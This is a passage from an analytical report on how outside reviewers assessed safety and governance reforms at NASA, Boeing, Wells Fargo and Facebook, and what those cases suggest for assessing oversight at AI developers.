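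Neither the group nor its critics could establish whether the technical authority would last. NASA could test the tank by flying, and the tank shed a large piece of foam in July 2005 on the first flight after Columbia. A safe landing wouldn't have tested the authority in the same way, because it could have resulted from either a good decision or luck. The evidence would have to come from later waiver requests, especially any that the authority refused when programme managers badly wanted approval.

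### Boeing's committee and its new reporting lines

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. Between April and August 2019, a temporary committee of Boeing's board reviewed how the company designed aircraft. The board then created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and Boeing adopted several of the temporary committee's proposals. Under these, all engineers would report through their managers to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. A new product safety organisation would report to both the chief engineer and the Aerospace Safety Committee. The board also separated the jobs of chair and chief executive.

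In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed most of a shareholder lawsuit over the board's conduct before these reforms to proceed. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that directors had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two crashes (The D&O Diary (2021)). She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* noted, so the case concerned the directors' duty of oversight and not the conduct of the managers who ran the aircraft programme.

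The judge's approach to missing records is useful to anyone who assesses a board. The shareholders had obtained board papers, and she thought it reasonable to infer that if those papers contained no evidence clearing the directors, no such evidence existed (Weil (2021)). Not For Private Gain did the opposite. Where it could not check whether OpenAI had kept a commitment, it presumed that OpenAI had. The judge's rule gives a board a strong reason to keep records, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) drew that lesson for directors. The rule can be unfair to directors who dealt with a problem by telephone. The judge applied it only to decide whether the case could continue, and the parties settled, so no trial tested the allegations.

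### What more than 250 interviews added

In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The panel first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Its members included NASA staff and at least five employees of the FAA, which regulates US aviation. One of those FAA employees ran the office that oversees Boeing.

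The panel split into three teams:

- The document team analysed more than 100 policies and procedures, part of over 4,000 pages that Boeing supplied.
- The survey team compared seven staff surveys, which Boeing and two unions had carried out.
- The interview team held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, over 11 weeks, with staff at Boeing and the FAA. At Boeing they ranged from production workers to senior executives and one director.

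The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing's written procedures for its safety management system, the company-wide process for finding and controlling hazards, followed international and FAA standards, so the documents alone would have supported a much better assessment. But many employees could not explain the system, and staff in all kinds of jobs doubted that it would last. The panel described a "disconnect" on safety between senior management and everyone else.

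The most useful finding for decision rights concerns the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs, witness tests and carry out inspections on behalf of the regulator, the FAA. They must judge independently of Boeing, which pays them. In 2021 Boeing separated the organisation that runs this work from its design engineers and business units, to protect these employees from pressure.

The panel asked these engineers whom they reported to. Some had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, despite the "on paper" change. The panel then compared their answers with Boeing's written procedures. None of the procedures it reviewed described how work should flow through the new structure, and several still referred to the old one. An auditor would say that two years after Boeing announced the reform, it had failed in both design and operation.

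The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, though managers could still affect an engineer's pay and place in the order for layoffs. Some delegated engineers reported that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or made unrequested changes to their assignments.

In 2019 Boeing introduced Speak Up, a portal for confidential reports. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, so information about safety problems often bypassed the portal. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the reports made to managers. Managers might also have to investigate complaints from within their own chain of command. If the board's safety committee relied on counts from the portal, it would see only some of employees' concerns, and a low count could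 mean either few problems or little trust in the portal.

Other findings concerned authority that an organization chart would not show. Boeing had detailed procedures for judging product safety decisions but none for determining which business decisions affected safety. Some interviewees thought that whether pilots' concerns reached the top depended on who held the executive jobs at the time. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated engineers, without consulting either. An investigator who interviewed only Boeing's staff might have missed these agreements.

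### The limits of the panel's evidence

Boeing had considerable influence over how the panel worked. Every request went through two company contacts. Members signed confidentiality agreements that prevented them from using assistants and from publishing proprietary material, so outsiders can't check the findings against the documents. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them, and some panel members thought staff treated the interviews as an audit. These conditions would tend to make employees more guarded, so the criticism they still voiced deserves more weight. The panel mostly wrote that "some" or "many" people held a view, which makes it hard to judge how common each problem was.

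The panel also could not tell whether the reforms worked. It asked for measurements of Boeing's efforts to protect its delegated engineers, and Boeing supplied none. It concluded that the company was not actively monitoring whether those efforts had any effect. When Boeing did measure something, it often counted activity, such as how many employees had finished safety training, but not what they had learned.

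On 5 January 2024, when the expert panel had nearly finished its work, the cover of an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight (AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024)). Accident investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the cover in place. The expert panel, which Congress had not asked to investigate accidents, did not link this one to any particular reform. It wrote only that serious quality problems that became public during its work had deepened its concerns. One accident is weak evidence of whether Boeing had become safer since 2019, and this failure arose in production, while the reorganised reporting lines were mainly for engineers. The accident could still count against the reform, because Boeing may have changed who decided about designs while leaving a comparable danger on the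 assembly line.

### Progress since the panel's report

The panel gave Boeing six months to prepare an action plan. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA itself and two for both. The FAA said it was tracking the completion of each one but did not say how many Boeing had completed (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024)).

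A full count of completed recommendations would still be a weak guide to who decides at Boeing. For example, Boeing could meet the recommendation to update its procedures by editing them while engineers still reported to their old supervisors. The panel also recommended that Boeing find a way to evaluate whether the new structure worked. Outsiders would learn more from the published results of that evaluation than from the other completed items.

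Boeing's record with earlier promises is a good reason to ask for results. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected only small safety benefits from a formal safety management system. In a 2015 settlement it pledged to introduce one, but the FAA did not accept the system for Boeing's airliner business until 2020, after both crashes. In Boeing's notice to shareholders for 2023, its chairman wrote that the system had matured. A year later, the Senate Commerce Committee published a statement on the panel's findings, arguing that Boeing and the FAA needed such systems in reality and "not in name".

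### Which tests could work at an AI developer

The assessors of NASA and Boeing had different evidence and found the gaps in different ways.

| Assessors | Time since the reform | What they could see | Test that exposed the gap | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1990 | 4 years | NASA's safety budgets and the views of its safety managers | Asking who paid the safety staff | Whether the funding changed anyone's advice |
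| Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003 | 17 years | Emails, recordings, interviews and databases | Reconstructing one decision and looking for the safety staff's part in it | Whether a stronger office would have saved the crew |
| Return to Flight Task Group, 2005 | Under 2 years | Plans, briefings and simulations | Comparing the plan with the changes made, and watching managers in meetings | Whether the technical authority would last |
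| Delaware court, 2021 | Before Boeing's reforms | Board papers that shareholders had obtained | Looking for safety in the records | Whether directors did more than they recorded |
| Expert panel, 2024 | 2 to 5 years | Documents, surveys and interviews | Asking staff whom they reported to, and comparing the answers with the procedures | Whether the reforms made aircraft safer |

Most of these tests need no technical access to a model. The six METR employees inside Anthropic could ask its model testers who pays them, who writes their appraisals and whose objection would stop a release. This would be harder at OpenAI, which limits what Apollo may repeat from conversations with staff. About fifteen interviews, as in METR's autumn study of Anthropic, are enough to reconstruct a decision but not to find out whether staff in different teams and offices understand a reform the same way.

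Assessors will learn little from company-wide interviews about the committees promised under the White House Accord until those committees have been working for a few years, and by then developers may have released several generations of models. Assessors would probably do better to reconstruct one contested decision soon after each committee starts work and interview more widely later.

None of these assessors tested a board committee directly. The expert panel interviewed one Boeing director, and its published observations about the board rest on the 2023 notice to shareholders. The notice showed that the Aerospace Safety Committee advised on safety measures for executives' pay, and the panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. The panel did not report a case in which the committee had delayed an aircraft, refused a plan or demanded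 information that managers had not offered. Five years after Boeing created the committee, the most thorough outside review of the company's safety reforms therefore did not establish whether the committee had changed any decisions.

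## How ordered reforms at Wells Fargo and Facebook were assessed

Boeing's directors set up their safety committee themselves, and Boeing could carry on with its business without an outsider confirming that the committee worked. Federal regulators ordered the bank Wells Fargo and Facebook to change how their boards oversaw management and to bring in outsiders to check the changes. Wells Fargo also could not grow until it passed this check.

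### What Wells Fargo's directors asked and what they heard

For years, Wells Fargo branch staff opened accounts and applied for credit cards in customers' names without their consent, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets. In September 2016 two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined the bank $185 million. The bank later estimated that its staff had opened 3.5 million unauthorised accounts.

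Wells Fargo's independent directors hired a law firm, Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the results in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which is more than 90 pages long, whereas OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review.

According to the findings, the Wells Fargo board's Risk Committee had expressly asked how many people in total the retail bank had dismissed for sales abuses. Management's presentation in May 2015 mentioned 230 dismissals and left out the total. A year later, another board committee got accurate figures of 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015. The directors learned the overall number, about 5,300 in just over five years, only from the settlements with the regulators. They concluded that the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, and her risk officer had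 worked to keep such numbers from them.

The committee asked the right question but didn't get the answer, so an assessor who counts a committee's requests should also compare each reply with the company's own data.

The bank's risk staff were badly placed to correct the picture because those in the retail bank answered mainly to the people whose risks they were judging, and the chief risk officer could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt. In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees into a central department, with another 1,100 to follow. It also separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, dropped its sales goals, and took back or cancelled more than $180 million of executives' pay. Shareholders elected six new independent directors in 2017, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Bans Wells Fargo From Growing After Repeat Scandals* (2018).

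On paper, these reforms went further than most of what AI developers have announced. But the directors were investigating a failure that was partly their own. Stephen Sanger, who chaired the investigating committee, had been the board's lead independent director from 2012 to 2016. The committee listed three things the board should have done better, including pressing the chief executive sooner to replace Tolstedt. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, still judged that the committee's report had "failed miserably" at each of its aims.

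### What the bank had to prove

The Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banking groups, decided that Wells Fargo's own reforms were not enough. In February 2018 it ordered the bank to keep its total assets at or below their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, though the bank could still take deposits and make loans. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), every director had to sign the order, and the bank would replace four of them that year.

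In the letter *Performance of the Wells Fargo & Company Directors*, Gibson (2018), the Fed's head of supervision, credited the bank with "substantially reconstituting the board" but still required more of it. He also criticized the directors by repeating their own report's finding that they had accepted vague assurances from management without concrete plans. In a separate letter, *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company Board*, Gibson (2018) told Sanger that his performance had not met the Fed's expectations.

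The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out five steps that the bank had to complete before it could grow again:

1. Within 60 days, the directors had to send the Fed a plan for improving their own oversight, and the bank had to send one for managing its risks.
2. The Fed had to accept both plans in writing.
3. The bank had to carry them out.
4. Outside experts had to review the improvements, to the Fed's satisfaction.
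5. The Fed had to confirm in writing that the bank had met every condition.

Replacing directors was only a small part of the reforms ordered at Wells Fargo. The board's plan had to explain how directors would hold senior managers to account and get enough information to judge the risk departments for themselves. Risk staff had to report to the board or one of its committees, as well as to the chief risk officer.

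The order would remain in force after the cap was lifted. Once the improvements were part of everyday business, the bank had to pay for another outside review of whether they worked and would last, which is close to an auditor's test of operating effectiveness. The bank hired the reviewers, but the Fed had to accept them and approve the scope of their work, and it could order more reviews if the results did not satisfy it. The bank had more say in choosing its reviewers than firms did in the Gujarat experiment, where researchers assigned the auditors, but the arrangement is stricter than anything AI developers have agreed to.

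The order also put the burden of proof on the bank, so the Fed could keep the cap without showing that the board was still failing. Each month of delay held back Wells Fargo's growth while its competitors remained free to grow, whereas a fine would have been the same size however long the repairs took.

### Two rejected plans

The bank had itself asked for 30 September 2018 as the date for the first outside review. It missed that date by years.

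| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | The Fed imposes the cap |
| May 2018 | It rejects the first plans as "materially incomplete" |
| March 2019 | It rejects the revised plans; the chief executive, Tim Sloan, leaves |
| March 2020 | Congressional investigators report that the Fed has still not accepted a plan |
| April 2020 | The Fed lets the bank exclude emergency pandemic loans from the cap |
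| June 2025 | It lifts the cap |
| March 2026 | It ends the whole order |

The best evidence of what went wrong comes from *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority of the House Financial Services Committee, which the full committee never adopted. Congressional staff obtained about 330,000 pages of records from the bank, its directors and its regulators. The staff chose which emails to quote, but they printed several in full, so readers can check some of the interpretations.

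The most revealing evidence is an email Sloan sent to three directors in June 2018, when the bank was about to ask the Fed for more time on its plans. In its formal letter, the bank said it needed the time to develop "a robust response", but Sloan told the directors that his team could meet the deadline. He wanted the extension partly so that the incoming chief risk officer could review the plans, which would make her less likely to recommend fundamental changes. He also thought it would show the Fed that the bank cared about more than the cap. Two of the directors, including the chair, Elizabeth Duke, replied that his logic was sound.

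The request for more time can be read more charitably, since it is sensible to let a new risk officer study a plan before the bank submits it, and Sloan also expected further progress on the work to make approval more likely. But the directors knew that the bank's stated reason differed from its chief executive's, and nothing in the exchange shows them objecting. An assessor who saw only the formal letter would have concluded that the bank was being careful and wanted time to do the work properly.

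Other records show directors reluctant to take on the role the regulators had given them. The bank's 2016 settlements made the board ultimately responsible for putting things right. According to a regulator's notes, Duke questioned in November 2017 why letters came to her instead of to "the department manager". Another director, James Quigley, had complained a year earlier that the board was spending too much time on sales practices. These are regulators' notes, not transcripts, so the wording may be unfair to both. The board's decision about pay is easier to interpret. In March 2019, two days after the Fed had rejected the bank's plans again, Wells Fargo announced that the board had awarded Sloan $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million bonus. He announced his departure about two weeks later.

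The cap may have made the early plans worse. Managers aimed to finish the work by 31 July 2018 so that the outside review could follow, although the bank's internal auditors warned that this left too little time to check the fixes. After the first rejection, one director asked Duke whether the bank had rushed. In January 2019 Fed staff worried that leaders were designing the repairs around the date they wanted the cap to end. The severe penalty gave the bank a strong motive to look reformed quickly, but it still worked as intended at that stage because the Fed refused the plans, so the bank gained nothing by hurrying.

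Under the 2016 settlements, Wells Fargo hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton to examine its sales practices independently. The bank then cited legal privilege to withhold some board minutes and emails sent by Sloan, which would have shown what the board and chief executive discussed. When a regulator said the board believed that this had made no difference, a Grant Thornton representative answered that "we do not know what we do not know". Privilege could limit outside reviewers of AI developers in the same way, including METR at Anthropic.

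Like the directors in 2017, the House Financial Services Committee's separate *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo* stressed the bank's habit of deferring to the heads of its separate businesses. Duke and Quigley resigned within days of the majority's report, just before they were due to testify, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Two Wells Fargo Board Members Resign in Response to Congressional Pressure*. The new chief executive, Charles Scharf, had arrived five months earlier. Most of the people who eventually satisfied the Fed were therefore not the people who had signed its order.

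### Examiners who were already inside

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Wells Fargo had many examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at the largest ones all year. They can read internal records, question managers and, with their agency's backing, order changes.

In 2010 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) discussed roughly 700 employee complaints about manipulation of sales bonuses with Wells Fargo's senior managers, but it did not require an investigation. It planned to examine the bonus scheme in 2013 but instead did a "high-level" review that included a slide presentation from the bank. In 2017 the OCC's own ombudsman concluded that the agency had not acted in time.

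The Fed's record was similar. In 2012 it identified basic weaknesses in how Wells Fargo managed compliance, and in 2013 it reached a confidential agreement with the bank. It rejected the bank's first plan and accepted a revised one in December 2014. A year later it was still reporting serious failures in the areas the plan was supposed to fix. Congressional staff blamed the regulators' reliance on private letters, which left customers unaware of the problem and had few consequences for the bank.

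The head of the OCC, Joseph Otting, responded that he was confident in his staff's ability and resolve, according to RegReport's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response* (2020). The OCC's examiners had found the weaknesses, which is some defence of this model of supervision, but the OCC failed to make the bank fix them. If the examiners had been able to publish their conclusions in 2010, as METR can at Anthropic, the bank might have acted years earlier, although public warnings about a bank can also frighten its depositors.

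### How the cap ended and what stays secret

The cap on Wells Fargo's growth ended in June 2025, after seven years and four months. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had reviewed the bank's repairs and the outside assessments, and had made its own assessment of the bank's governance. Schroeder and Anand reported for Reuters that its governors voted unanimously. One of them, Michael Barr, had been in charge of supervision under the previous administration, so his vote makes it less likely that the decision was only the result of a change in politics. In a statement quoted in RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), Barr credited management, the board and strict supervision, and said the bank would continue to need all three.

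The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after the second outside review. The order had lasted eight years and a month. An earlier order, about mortgage lending at a former Wells Fargo subsidiary, lasted even longer, from 2011 to February 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Fed had found that the problems at the subsidiary had very similar causes to the accounts scandal.

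Neither notice about the 2018 order explains what persuaded the Fed. The Fed has not published the plans it finally accepted, the outside reviewers' reports or its own assessment, and the notices don't name the reviewers or give the date it accepted the plans. The order did not require publication, and US bank regulators treat such records as confidential. Outsiders know in detail how the bank failed up to 2019 because Congress obtained the papers, but they have only a few paragraphs about its success. They can't tell whether the directors now get full answers to their questions or have ever overruled Scharf.

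The Fed's approval is still stronger evidence than a company's announcement, because the Fed had twice refused the bank's plans and kept an expensive penalty in place through two changes of president. Even when it exempted pandemic loans in 2020, the Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) recorded that the bank had not yet met the conditions, and the bank had to give away the fees it earned from the emergency loans to small businesses. But the Fed's approval does not show which change mattered most, because the bank replaced its chief executive, much of its board and the structure of its risk department in the same few years.

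### Facebook's privacy committee

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could remove members of an ordinary board committee at will.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already put Facebook under a privacy order in 2012, with an outside assessor reporting every two years. That arrangement performed badly. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of a very large number of its users.

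In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a much tougher order, which a federal court approved in April 2020. It tried to limit Zuckerberg's control in several ways:

- Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee picks its members, and only a supermajority vote can remove them.
- The company had to appoint compliance officers whom the privacy committee approves. Only the committee can remove them.
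- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC, every quarter, that the company is complying. A false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties.
- An outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove, reviews the privacy programme every two years and reports to the committee every quarter. The assessor may not rely mainly on what management asserts.

These terms address several of the weaknesses found elsewhere. The committee has staff whom the chief executive can't dismiss and a source of information outside the company. His signature also makes it harder for him to claim later that nobody told him. But the committee oversees only a compliance programme, and management still decides which products to launch and what data they use. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it didn't change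 the company's business model or the incentives behind it.

In May 2023 the FTC claimed that Facebook, by then part of Meta, had broken its commitments. The assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which the FTC considered broad and serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and had let some outside developers keep receiving users' data after promising to cut them off. It proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied.

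Meta called this "a political stunt" and complained that the FTC had not raised its concerns with the company first. It had some grounds for arguing that the claims were old, since Facebook itself had announced the fault with developers' access in 2020. Meta asked a federal judge to stop the proceeding. He decided in November 2023 that he had no power to do so, and Meta then sued the FTC on constitutional grounds. In March 2024, courts refused to halt the agency's case while that suit continued.

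The FTC had made no final ruling on its proposals by the end of 2024. Its leadership changed in January 2025, and a change like that can stall a case or end it without a finding. The order runs for 20 years, so the privacy committee, certifications and assessments are still required in 2026.

The new assessor's critical findings are an improvement on PwC's clean report, and the ban on relying mainly on management's word may be one reason. The findings are evidence that the assessor was willing to find fault, but they are much weaker evidence about the committee. No public record shows committee members refusing a certification, dismissing a compliance officer or forcing a change to a product. If they received the assessor's reports every quarter, the most useful evidence would be what they did about the gaps before the FTC acted.

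### Penalties, access, time and publication

The two orders differ most in what happens when the company falls short.

| | Wells Fargo | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Power to penalise | The cap stayed until the Fed was satisfied, and the Fed could add restrictions | The FTC can ask a court for penalties or try to change the order, but has to make a case |
| Access | Examiners on site, plus outside reviewers whom the Fed had to accept | An assessor whom the FTC can reject, plus signed certifications |
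| Length | Until the bank proved its reforms: seven years for the cap, eight for the order | A fixed 20 years |
| Publication | Short notices; Congress published internal records in 2020 | The order's terms and the FTC's summary of the assessor's findings |

Wells Fargo lost business for as long as it failed to satisfy the Fed, while Meta could keep launching products as the dispute over its compliance continued. The FTC's proposed ban on new products would have put Meta in a position closer to Wells Fargo's. A judge in California's suit against OpenAI could in principle order something similar, for instance by limiting the size of new training runs until an outside expert confirmed that someone independent could stop an unsafe evaluation. Under such an order, OpenAI could still sell its existing models, just as Wells Fargo could still lend.

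Under such a penalty, executives might design the reforms to get it lifted as quickly as possible, a risk seen at Wells Fargo. The authority would need enough expertise to refuse a poor plan, as the Fed had after decades of supervising banks. An AI developer could also release several generations of models in the eight years Wells Fargo took to finish its reforms. Annual reviews, each covering a few real decisions, would therefore suit an AI developer better than one long programme assessed only at the end.

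Neither order gave the public enough information to judge the reforms. Publishing an assessor's full report might expose customers' data or security weaknesses, but publishing the number of times a committee sent a plan back would not.

Courts and prosecutors also appoint monitors to watch companies that have broken the law, but there is little evidence on whether this works. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its agreements with companies, many of which involved monitors, improved their conduct. Monitored companies are usually the worst offenders, so comparing them with other companies is unreliable. Secrecy makes monitoring even harder to assess. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failures in its controls against money laundering. A monitor followed its progress for five years, and in 2017 an appeals court overturned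 an order to make one of his reports public.
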